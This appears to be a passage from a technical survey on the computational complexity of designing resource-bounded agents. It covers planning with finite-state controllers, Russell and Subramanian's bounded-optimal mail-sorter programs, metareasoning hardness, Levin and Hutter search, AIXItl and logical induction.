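*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) examines how hard it is to find a small plan that reaches a goal with at least a given probability. The plans are finite-state controllers in which each step has one action and the resulting state determines the next step. In one example, an agent builds a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time, and building a castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging twice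 and then building succeeds with probability 0.4375. A slightly larger plan, which digs up to three times but stops as soon as there is a moat and then builds, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs only 1.75 times on average. A plan with a loop can keep trying until the castle is built.

When the input lists every state, finding the best unrestricted plan is in P, but finding the best plan of a given size is NP-complete. The proof resembles the one for agents that see nothing. The environment picks a clause at random, and the agent sets the variables one by one. Here the agent can see which clause it must satisfy, so an unrestricted plan sets the variables to suit that clause. But the size limit gives the plan only enough steps to set each variable once, so it has no room for different instructions for different clauses and must use one assignment that satisfies them all.

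The hard cases are those with intermediate limits on plan size, so the difficulty doesn't increase steadily as the limit gets tighter. If the plan has only one step, a designer can try every action. If the plan can have as many steps as there are states, and can loop, it can represent the best unrestricted policy, and Littman and colleagues show that the problem is again in P.

The comparison is reversed when the input describes the states by rules, as with the environment of 100 switches. Finding the best unrestricted plan is then EXP-complete, so it is provably outside P. Finding a small plan without loops is NP^PP-complete. PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. NP^PP contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. In the lock example, this means asking whether some setting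 of the agent's variables opens the lock for most settings of the hidden ones. NP^PP contains Σ2p and lies within PSPACE.

Evaluating a given small plan in these environments is PP-complete if the plan has no loops and PSPACE-complete if it has loops. Even checking whether such a plan reaches the required probability may therefore be infeasible, whereas evaluating a small plan is quick if the input lists every state.

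Decision trees are another way to keep a policy small. A tree selects an action by a short series of tests on the state, so people can follow how each action is chosen. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) proves that finding the best tree policy for an MDP is NP-hard even if the agent makes only one decision. In that case, the hard part is choosing the tests, because the best action for each outcome is then easy to find.

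When an agent makes several decisions, choosing the actions can be hard too. *Interpretable Optimal Stopping* (2018) considers an agent that must decide when to stop a process, such as waiting for a better price. The problem is NP-hard even if the designer has fixed all the tests and only has to choose "stop" or "continue" for each outcome. The choices interact because the same process may produce different outcomes as time passes, and stopping at one prevents the process from reaching later ones.

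Finding the best unrestricted policy and then looking for a small tree that reproduces it can work badly. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) gives an example in which the best policy reaches an exit in 12.8 steps on average, but a tree needs up to four tests in a row to represent it, while a policy that takes 13.3 steps needs only two. When several policies are equally good, this shortcut may also start from one that no small tree can represent, even though a small tree could represent another. On very small problems, a computer can search the trees directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports a proof that no tree with at most two tests in a row beats the one it found for a game on a four-by-four grid.

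Taking away the agent's perception can increase the difficulty even more. Suppose the environment is history-independent and the agent must be certain to reach a goal without passing through a bad state. If the agent can see the state, the designer can easily find such an agent by working backwards from the goal and skipping bad states. Laurence and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that the problem is PSPACE-hard for an oblivious agent, which cannot see the state, if its number of actions is unlimited.

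### The same environments with and without a limit

The table compares the main design problems with and without a limit on the agent. A plan is "small" if it is no larger than the description of the environment.

| Environment | Unrestricted agent | Limited agent |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent, non-deterministic | PSPACE-complete | Σ2p-complete (reactive) |
| History-dependent, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete (reactive) |
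| History-independent, fully observed | In P | In P (reactive) |
| POMDP, finite number of steps | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete (memoryless) |
| POMDP, infinite number of steps with discounting | Undecidable | NP-complete (small controller); NP-hard and in PSPACE (small controller with random choices) |
| Several possible POMDPs, finite number of steps | PSPACE-complete | ∃R-complete (knows only the time and latest signal) |
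| MDP with every state listed | In P | NP-complete (small plan); NP-hard (decision tree) |
| MDP with states described by rules | EXP-complete | NP^PP-complete (small plan without loops); PSPACE-complete (small plan with loops) |

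## Cases in which a bounded-optimal program can be computed

Russell and Subramanian restricted both the environment and the programs and found several cases in which the design problem is easy. The designer chooses a list of ready-made procedures, and the machine works through it until a deadline arrives. For several kinds of deadline, a computer can quickly find the best list and prove that no other is better. But the designer must already know how good each procedure is and how long it takes.

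### Agents that run a list of procedures

Russell and Subramanian consider environments made up of separate episodes. In each episode the agent faces one decision, and its action ends the episode. The next situation is random, with the same probabilities every time. Total utility is the sum of the utilities from each episode. Since an action has no effect on later episodes, a program that does better on average in a single episode also does better overall.

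"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" uses the example of a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has finished with the current one.

The agent has n decision procedures, which in the mail sorter are neural networks. Procedure i has a running time t_i and a quality q_i, which is the expected reward for taking the action it recommends. An agent program is a fixed sequence of procedures, which the machine runs in order on the same percept. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, the machine takes the action that the highest-quality finished procedure recommends. If none has finished, it receives no reward.

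This machine can run far fewer programs than a general-purpose computer. For example, it can't combine the networks' outputs by voting, or stop early because a letter is easy to read. A sequence that is bounded-optimal on this machine might therefore perform worse than a program that a more flexible machine could run.

### Known deadlines and fixed time costs

If the deadline always comes at a known time, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Running anything else first would only use up time, because the agent gets no credit for having an answer earlier.

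Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, each written as a quality and a running time in seconds: r1 = (0.2, 2), r2 = (0.5, 5) and r3 = (0.7, 7). The best program is r2 with a deadline at 6 seconds and r3 with a deadline at 8 seconds.

Suppose there is no deadline, but each second of running time reduces utility by c. The best program is again a single procedure, the one with the largest q_i − c × t_i. In the example, q_i = 0.1 × t_i for every procedure, so r3 is best when c is below 0.1, and every procedure has a negative net utility when c is above 0.1.

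### A deadline at a random time

Letters don't arrive at regular intervals, so the designer of a mail sorter may know only how likely the deadline is to come at each moment. Russell and Subramanian assume that the agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives, so it can act immediately. They leave aside the case where the agent gets no signal and may miss the deadline.

When the deadline is random, it can be worth running a quick procedure first so that the agent has something to act on if the deadline comes early, although this delays every later procedure.

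Let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t, and let T_i be the time at which the i-th procedure in the sequence finishes. If the m procedures in the sequence s run in increasing order of quality, the value of s is

V(s) = sum over i from 1 to m of [P(T_(i+1)) − P(T_i)] × q_i

The bracketed term is the probability that the deadline comes after procedure i finishes but before the next one does. For the last procedure, P(T_(m+1)) is set to 1 because no procedure follows it.

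In the example, the deadline is equally likely to come at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. In the sequence r1 r2, the first procedure finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The deadline comes between those times with probability 0.5 and later with probability 0.3, so the value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table gives the values of all the sequences in increasing order of quality.

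| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 7 | 0.21 |
| r1 r2 | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r1 r3 | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| r2 r3 | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| r1 r2 r3 | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian name r1 r2 as the bounded-optimal program, but three others are equally good. Two of them include r3, which can't finish before the last possible deadline and so makes no difference. The third is r2 alone, which ties with r1 r2 by a coincidence of the numbers. Running r1 first gives the agent a reward of 0.2 if the deadline comes during the 5 seconds that r2 takes, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the program's value. It also delays r2 by 2 seconds, which lowers the value by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If r1 had a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2, r1 r2 would have a value of 0.30 and would be better than any procedure run alone.

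### Finding the best sequence without trying them all

Three procedures can form 15 non-empty sequences without repeating any procedure. Russell and Subramanian prove that the designer can ignore more than half of them. If a worse procedure comes right after a better one, the designer can delete the worse one, because the agent would never act on its answer and every later procedure will finish sooner. Therefore, at least one optimal sequence has its procedures in increasing order of quality.

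The designer can also delete a procedure if the next one is faster and at least as good, so some optimal sequence has running times that never decrease. Adding a better procedure at the end never lowers the value, because the agent already has an answer from the earlier ones. Some optimal sequence therefore ends with the highest-quality procedure, even if that procedure never finishes in time, like r3 in the example.

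Once the order is settled, the designer only has to decide which procedures to include. With n procedures, that leaves 2^n candidate sequences, including the empty one. There are 8 candidates for three procedures but about 10^12 for 40.

Dynamic programming, a method that solves small versions of a problem first and stores the answers, avoids trying them all. Number the procedures in increasing order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure i at time t. If the procedure before it was k, then k finished at time t − t_i. Adding procedure i raises the agent's reward from q_k to q_i whenever the deadline comes after t. So

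S(i, t) = max over k < i of ( S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) × [1 − P(t)] )

where k = 0 means that i comes first, and its quality and value are 0.

In the example, S(1, 2) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Adding r2 gives S(2, 7) = 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25, and adding r3 gives S(3, 14) = 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.25. The other sequences that end with r3 have values of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.25, so the best value is 0.25.

The table covers every ordered sequence, so it certifies the optimum as well as finding it. It can do this without listing the sequences because the gain from adding a procedure depends only on when that procedure finishes and how good the previous answer was.

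### How long the calculation takes

If L is the sum of all the running times, the table has about n × L entries, and filling in each one requires comparing up to n possible predecessors, so the whole calculation takes O(n²L) time. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, L is 820, and the calculation needs at most about 1.3 million comparisons.

The number of comparisons depends on the unit of time, however. If the designer measures the same running times in microseconds, L becomes a million times larger and the number of comparisons rises to about 1.3 trillion, more than the number of ordered sequences. Each running time takes only six more digits to write, so the method is not polynomial in the length of the input. Russell and Subramanian note that standard rounding methods turn it into a fully polynomial approximation scheme. The designer can then choose how close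 the result must be to the best value, and the scheme's running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

For some distributions, the designer can find an exact optimum without keeping track of time at all.

| Deadline | Time to find an optimal program |
|---|---|
| At a known time, or a fixed cost per second | O(n) |
| Uniform over an interval longer than L | O(n²) |
| Uniform over an interval shorter than L | O(n³) |
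| Exponential | O(n²) |
| Any known distribution | O(n²L) |

With a uniform distribution, the probability that the deadline comes while a procedure is running depends on how long the procedure takes, not on when it starts. With an exponential distribution, if the deadline hasn't come yet, the chance that it comes in the next second is always the same, so the remaining problem is the same whenever the agent gets to it. The worked example belongs in the third row because its running times add up to 14 seconds and the deadline comes within 10. Some sequences therefore run past the last possible deadline. The calculation takes longer because the designer has to cut these sequences short and can't assume that the best procedure comes last.

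Russell and Subramanian had no proof that the general case is hard. They cite a 1994 result by John Binder that any algorithm limited to looking up values of P(t) one at a time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case. The dynamic program is consistent with this bound, since it may need up to L lookups and L can be exponential in the number of digits. But the bound doesn't establish how hard the problem is when the input contains a formula for the distribution, because an algorithm might learn more from reading the formula than from looking up its values. That question appears to still be open.

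*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) later proved that a similar problem is hard. In this problem, an agent has several unfinished plans, such as taking a bus or a taxi to the airport. Each plan has its own deadline, and the agent wants to maximize the probability that at least one is ready in time. If two plans each need five more minutes of computation and both expire in six, the agent should put all its effort into one of them.

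Shperberg and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even when the agent knows the deadlines. In their proof all the plans have the same deadline, a case that is trivial for the mail sorter because only its best finished procedure matters. Here, each additional plan raises the agent's chance of success, so the agent wants to fit in as many good plans as possible, as in the knapsack problem. The proof therefore doesn't apply to Russell and Subramanian's problem.

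### Forty networks in a simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested their method on a simulated mail sorter with 40 networks, whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59% for one second, 84% for two and 99% for five. They also added a procedure that takes no time and recommends sending the letter to a reject bin.

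They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule was to use the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters, and the other was to use one that finishes in time for 90% of letters. Each single network could also reject a letter if it ran out of time.

The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters per minute, where the sequence had an advantage of about 7% without needing extra computing power. When letters came more slowly, the sequence gained mainly by rejecting fewer of them, because a quick network had usually produced an answer even if the next letter came early. The first rule of thumb did as well as the best single network when the average gap was at most 2 seconds, but far worse when it was above 5 seconds.

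In another test, the gaps became more variable but still averaged 20 seconds. The sequence's advantage grew, although its own performance hardly changed. Russell and Subramanian suggest that an agent in an unpredictable environment should generally have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

The 7% depends on the accuracy formula used in the example, so it isn't an estimate for real mail sorters. The example still shows that a provably optimal program can be noticeably better than an obvious design. The mail-sorting chip that inspired it used a single network.

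### Learning the procedures

A designer may have to learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. Russell and Subramanian assume a learning algorithm that looks for the best procedure of each running time in some programming language and estimates its quality. Suppose that each learned procedure is at most ε worse than the best one with the same running time, and that each estimate is wrong by at most ε_q. If the designer then computes the sequence l that looks best according to the estimates,

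V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The proof uses the sequence s of learned procedures with the same running times as those in l_opt. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of its procedures' qualities, so s is at most ε worse than l_opt. The designer can mistakenly prefer l to s only if the estimated value of l is too high or that of s is too low. Each of those errors is at most ε_q, so l is at most ε + 2ε_q worse than l_opt. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the designer loses at most 0.04.

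Learning can also fail by bad luck. If each procedure misses its error bound with probability δ, and each estimate with probability δ_q, Russell and Subramanian claim that the result holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in l_opt. This looks slightly too optimistic, because the designer might pick any of the learned procedures, so the estimates need to be accurate for all of them. With 40 learned procedures, m = 5, and δ = δ_q = 0.001, the published formula gives 99%, but allowing for errors in all 40 estimates gives 95.5%.

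For some languages, the number of examples required grows only polynomially with the complexity of the procedures and the precision the designer wants. But the designer also has to find a procedure that fits the examples well, which is also a search over programs. Hirahara proved that finding a short program that fits a list of examples is NP-hard, which suggests that this step can be infeasible in a rich language. Russell and Subramanian's theorem applies to languages in which learning works, so it doesn't remove that difficulty.

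### What the method takes for granted

The dynamic program is fast because each procedure affects the rest of the sequence only through its quality and running time. If the second network could reuse work done by the first and then needed only 3 seconds instead of 5, the designer would have to track which of the n procedures had already run, and there are up to 2^n combinations. Russell and Subramanian leave such cases for later work.

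They also assume that a procedure takes the same time on every input and that the designer knows the deadline distribution. They relax the second assumption with a program that works for any distribution if it runs on a machine four times as fast.

The most important assumption is that the designer starts with the procedures, their qualities and their running times. Measuring a network's quality is fairly easy if the designer has many letters with known zip codes. Building good networks is much harder, and the method does not help with that. It certifies only the best way to arrange the given procedures. Finding the best program that could run on the mail sorter's chip would still require searching through every program the chip could run.

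### Dividing time among several parts

Larger agents may consist of several parts that have to share the available time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problems of controlling systems built from anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready at any moment and improve it as they run. A mail sorter might use one such algorithm to clean up the image, another to read the digits and a third to compare the result with a list of addresses. The designer has to decide how to divide the available time among them.

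According to Russell and Subramanian, Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that the best division of time among a program's parts takes only linear time to find if the parts form a tree in which each part receives input from at most a fixed number of others. Each part in a tree passes its output to only one other part, so the designer can take two connected parts, work out the best way to divide every possible amount of time between them, and then treat them as one part. This method fails if two later parts use the same output, such as a cleaned-up image, because time spent producing it helps both. Zilberstein and Russell found that the problem is NP-hard for programs in general.

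Dividing computing time among problems can be hard even when the problems are independent. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units, but only by spending all six on the third city, so one extra hour can change the whole plan.

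Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether the savings can reach a given target is NP-complete. They reduce from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some set of items has a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least V. An item with weight c and value v becomes an algorithm that saves nothing for its first c steps and then saves one unit per step until it has saved v. Suppose the agent has C + V steps and needs to save V units. Saving them takes V steps, which leaves at most C steps for the unproductive beginnings, so the agent must choose algorithms that correspond to a solution of the knapsack problem.

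Dividing computation steps among algorithms is hard because an algorithm's first steps may gain nothing. If every algorithm has diminishing returns, so that each step gains no more than the one before, the agent can always spend its next step where it gains the most, and the problem is in P. The planning problem that Shperberg and colleagues studied can also be solved in polynomial time if the deadlines are known and returns diminish in a suitable sense. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often have a setup phase with no improvement. An algorithm may also stop improving until it switches to a different way of searching.

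### Deciding what to compute next

In the newspaper example, the company knows in advance what each hour of computation will achieve. An agent usually doesn't, and what it should compute next may depend on what it has just found out.

Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Finding gold at the first site is worth 5, silver at the second 3 and copper at the third 2, while not digging is worth 1. The probability of gold is 1/8, and silver and copper each have a probability of 1/2. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the other two tests take two units each. The robot should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver. If there is no silver, it should test for copper.

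The tests can also represent computation steps that evaluate an action. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-hard to decide which action to evaluate first, even when a single step reveals an action's value and every value is −1, 0 or 1. They couldn't show that the general problem is in NP, and suggest it may be PSPACE-complete.

Another example is a robot that stops at a gap in the floor, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It has time for only a few tests to find out which. If the type of gap determines the result of every test, planning the tests is NP-hard, because the robot needs a small set of tests that together rule out all the wrong answers. If the same test on the same gap can give different results by chance, the problem is PSPACE-hard. The robot chooses a test, gets a random result and chooses again, much as in a game where the agent and the environment take turns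 setting variables.

Russell and Subramanian's machine makes no such choices, because it runs the same sequence whatever the procedures recommend. In other settings, a fixed sequence can be worse than one that adapts. Shperberg and colleagues give an example with three plans in which the best fixed schedule succeeds with probability 0.75, while an agent that switches to a different second plan when the first fails unusually early succeeds with probability 0.755.

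Conitzer and Sandholm conclude from their results only that an agent can't always follow the policy that decision theory recommends. They suggest looking for approximations and easy special cases, and they don't regard the results as an argument against metareasoning, the practice of reasoning about which computations to perform.

Even a polynomial-time method may be too slow for an agent that has to run it under time pressure. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers agents that must decide how much time to spend planning how to reach a goal in an MDP. Optimal metareasoning for this problem is P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in P. The paper still calls it "utterly impractical", because it takes appreciably more computation than the planning itself. To decide whether to keep planning, the agent needs to know how its planner's results would change,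 and simulating the planner would defeat the purpose. The agent would also have to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which leads to an infinite regress. The mail sorter avoids this regress because its designer computes the sequence before the first letter arrives.

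## Programs that provably keep up with every rival

Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, run on a machine four times as fast, can do at least as well as the best sequence even if its designer doesn't know when letters are likely to arrive. Other constructions run or test every candidate program themselves, so the designer doesn't have to find even one good program. This usually causes a slowdown that grows exponentially with the length of the rival they have to match.

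### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Computer scientists rarely insist on the fastest possible sorting program. They are satisfied if its running time on long lists is within a constant factor of the fastest. Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) applies the same tolerance to agents. A program l has this property on a machine M if there are fixed numbers k and n0 such that, for every rival l' and every n above n0,

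V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l', M, n, E)

Here V* is a program's lowest value across environments of complexity n, and kM is M with k times the speed (or memory). An average-case version compares expected values over the whole class and has no n0. The definition speeds up the machine rather than just giving the program more time, because each program controls how long it computes before acting.

Russell and Subramanian prove in Theorem 8 that the usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of ABO. Suppose an agent receives a problem as its first percept, scores 0 for a wrong answer, and scores more the sooner it gives a right one. On a machine k times as fast, it finishes in 1/k of the time. Its worst-case score there is at least as high as a rival's on the original machine if and only if its worst-case running time, measured on the original machine, is at most k times the rival's. Blum's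 speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, so those problems have no ABO program.

The worst-case definition places no condition on environments up to complexity n0. If the class of environments has a most complex member, every program qualifies, because one can choose n0 above that member's complexity. The definition therefore rules out no program for ordinary chess, and needs something like a family of games on larger and larger boards to be useful.

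Russell and Subramanian's definition also requires k and n0 to be the same for every rival. This is too strict if programs can be arbitrarily long. For any given input length, some rival stores a table of all the right answers, so a program that keeps up with all such rivals would have to be about as fast as a table lookup. The difficulty disappears if n0 may depend on the rival. It also disappears if M has finite program memory, since there are then only finitely many rivals.

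### One program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian call a program universally ABO if it is ABO for a whole family of utility functions that rank actions the same way but differ in how time matters. To build one, the designer picks a unit of time shorter than any procedure takes, then finds the best program for a known deadline of 1 unit, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The universal program runs these programs one after another. The mail-sorter example has three procedures, r1 = (0.2, 2), r2 = (0.5, 5) and r3 = (0.7, 7). With a unit of one second, nothing finishes by the first deadline, r1 is best for the second and third, and r3 is best for the fourth.

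The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. Suppose a rival acts after t seconds on M. The first deadline at or after t is less than 2t. All the parts up to and including the one for that deadline take less than twice the deadline in total (for example, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is less than 2 × 8), and so less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, they finish within t seconds. The last part is the best program for its deadline, which is no earlier than t, so its answer is at least as good as the rival's.

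If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds, the best sequence on the original machine has a value of 0.25. On the faster machine, the universal program finishes r1 after 0.5 seconds and r3 after 2.75, for a value of about 0.55. Most of this gain comes from the extra speed, since the best sequence on the faster machine has a value of about 0.58. On the original machine, the universal program has a value of 0.16. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation of a mail sorter, the universal program had higher throughput and accuracy than the best sequence at every arrival rate, but it again ran at four times the speed.

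The universal program still needs optimal parts. For the mail sorter, each part is the best single procedure that finishes in time. For a general-purpose machine, finding the best program for a known deadline is the original search problem, and the designer has to solve it once for every deadline. The parts can instead be ABO themselves, but the overall factor is then four times the largest factor of any part. An infinite list of parts may have no largest factor.

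The agent also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the agent stops then and takes the best action found so far. If there is no signal and each second carries a fixed penalty, the right time to stop depends on the size of the penalty. Russell and Subramanian then supply an "aspiration level", the quality that the best program for that penalty would reach, and the agent acts as soon as one of its parts reaches it. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, the best program on the original machine is r3, which acts after 7 seconds and scores 0.35 after the penalty. With an aspiration level of 0.7, the universal program on the faster machine acts after 2.75 seconds and scores about 0.56. But to set this level, the designer must know how good the best program's answer would be.

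### Levin's universal search

For many problems, a designer can match the best program without knowing anything about it. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin stated that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the input length. A search problem is one whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. Levin later recalled that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this optimality too abstract and was more interested in the paper's other result, on what are now called NP-complete problems.

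*Universal Search* (2003), a blog post, explains the method for factoring. The search numbers all programs and spends half its time on the first, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. Whenever a program outputs a number, the search checks whether it is a factor. If the fastest factoring program is number i, the search takes at most about 2^i times as long as that program.

Numbering programs in order of length makes i itself exponentially large, so the usual version gives a program of l bits a share 2^−l of the time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states the resulting bound. For every program p that solves the problem,

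time of the search ≤ 2^l(p) × (time of p + time to check its answer)

where l(p) is the length of p in bits. For a 100-bit program the factor is 2^100, or about 10^30, as in the Gödel machine's proof search. The factor is the same for inputs of every size, so in the language of complexity theory the search is as fast as the best program.

The exact schedule matters little to the theory. Hutter compares this version with a cruder one that gives half the time to the first program, a quarter to the second, and so on. The better search is itself a program, so the cruder search runs it as one of its candidates. The cruder search is therefore slower by at most a constant factor, though a large one.

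A designer who can evaluate agent programs quickly could use Levin's search to look for one with value at least v. This would take at most 2^l times as long as the best design method that fits in l bits. However, if no program reaches v, the search runs forever unless the designer combines it with a method that tries every program. The search can therefore find a bounded-optimal program without showing that nothing better exists. It is also of little use where checking an answer takes as long as computing it, as in Hutter's example of multiplying two large matrices.

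The factor 2^l(p) depends on the rival, whereas ABO requires one factor for all rivals. Levin's *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem* explains that whether the constants must be large is an open question. Levin asks, for example, whether every algorithm for colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether there is a "perfect" one that can't. Levin suspects that the constants need not be enormous, because people prove difficult theorems with brains that evolved for jumping in trees.

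This is weak evidence, since mathematicians have already learned concepts and methods that make a new idea short to write down, and each bit removed halves the factor. If stored knowledge reduces a 100-bit program to 20 bits, the factor falls from 10^30 to about a million. The same applies to trained AI systems, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) uses Levin's bound to compare a general solver with one designed for a single task. A better algorithm might also reduce the factor. In 2010 Luca Trevisan asked, in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, whether the dependence on program length could be polynomial instead of exponential. If it were quadratic, the factor for 100 bits would be about 10,000.

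### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter showed how to avoid the exponential factor for programs that come with the right proofs. The user supplies a program or a formal specification of a function, and the algorithm looks for faster programs that compute the same function. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, the main idea is to search through proofs instead of programs. The algorithm therefore never has to check an answer, and it also works for matrix multiplication. It runs three processes side by side:

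1. The first gets 10% of the time and generates every proof in some formal system. It keeps each program p for which it finds a proof that p computes the right function within a time bound t_p(x) on every input x.
2. The second gets another 10% and calculates these bounds for the current input, to find the program with the lowest one.
3. The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, each time using the best program then available.

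For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. The 5 arises because the repeated restarts can use up to 4 × t_p(x) steps, and the third process gets only 80% of the time.

The ordinary method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen's method takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knows whether there is a method that takes a multiple of n² log n. If there is, and it has the required proofs, Hutter's algorithm already runs within about five times that method's time bound on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

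"Large enough" can mean impractically large. If the shortest proof about p has L bits, c_p is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², or roughly 10^309 steps for a 1,000-bit proof. The proof search doesn't depend on the input, so a modified version can remember its progress and take these steps only once, but even that is infeasible. The other constant, d_p, is exponential in the combined length of the program and its time bound. It multiplies the time needed to calculate the bound, so it matters little if the bound is a simple formula such as 2n³. If no simple bound is available, the algorithm can use the program's own running time as the bound, but calculating that takes as long as running the program, so the large multiplicative factor returns.

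The algorithm doesn't contradict Blum's speed-up theorem, because it excludes programs that have no proof of correctness. Hutter also shows that some program satisfies the time bound above and is within a fixed number of bits of the shortest program provably equivalent to the original. So a designer with little program memory doesn't have to give up asymptotic speed, at least among programs with proofs.

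Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the formal system can't prove that Hutter's algorithm computes the same function as the original program, because such a proof would establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A check that required a proof of equivalence in that system before replacing the original program would therefore reject Hutter's algorithm.

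### AIXItl

An agent in an unknown environment can't check whether an action was right, and it can't try every program in the real world to see which earns the most. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, chooses between programs by comparing their own estimates of future reward. A bad program could always output the highest possible estimate, so AIXItl considers only programs with a proof that they never overestimate. The designer limits each program's length to l, its computing time per action to t, and the length of its proof to l_P.

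1. Before acting, AIXItl goes through all strings of l_P bits. It keeps each program for which one of them proves that the program's estimates never exceed its expected reward, calculated with AIXI's weights for the possible environments. It then discards programs longer than l bits.
2. At each time step, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. If a program doesn't finish in time, its estimate counts as 0.
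3. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Choosing an action takes about 2^l × t steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is more than 10^36 steps. The setup takes another l_P² × 2^l_P steps, which is usually far more, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

Hutter proves that the estimate behind AIXItl's choice is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. This doesn't guarantee that AIXItl earns at least as much reward. A program may play well without being able to estimate its prospects, or its estimates may be sound but have no short proof of soundness. AIXItl may also switch programs at every step. This does no harm between chess games, but during a game the new program may be unable to continue the previous one's plan.

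Hutter first described this construction in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The best result he could think of then was an agent that needs only time t and is at least as intelligent as every rival with the same time limit. He later added that such an agent may not exist. A bounded-optimal program always exists on a finite machine, but it only has to be best on average over a given class of environments, whereas Hutter wanted an agent at least as good as every rival after every possible history.

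### Beliefs that no fast trader can exploit

A weaker kind of guarantee requires only that no efficient rival can profit for ever from the agent's mistakes. The first example concerns beliefs about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a reasoner who obeyed the laws of probability perfectly would have to be certain of it without calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computer can meet.

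"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and each day the reasoner buys and sells shares at its current probabilities. A deductive process publishes more theorems over time, for example all those with a proof of at most n characters on day n. A trader is a program that chooses its day-n trades based on the prices, in time polynomial in n. It exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Winnings and losses are possible if they occur under some assignment of truth values that the published theorems haven't ruled out. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader exploits.

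Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every n. A trader can sell one share, wait until the deductive process settles the question, and then sell another. It gains 50 cents about nine times in ten and loses 50 cents otherwise, so it makes 40 cents per share on average and its total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. If no fast program can predict the digits, the inductor's prices approach 10 cents.

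To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues set prices against all traders at once:

1. List every trader and make copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Stop a copy before it can lose more than its budget.
2. Combine the copies into one trading firm, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b).
3. On day n, search for prices at which that day's trades can earn the firm at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

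The firm's total profit can then never exceed $1. If some trader could make unlimited profits with limited risk, one of its copies would do the same inside the firm. The other copies can lose only a limited amount, so the firm's profit would be unlimited too, which contradicts the $1 limit.

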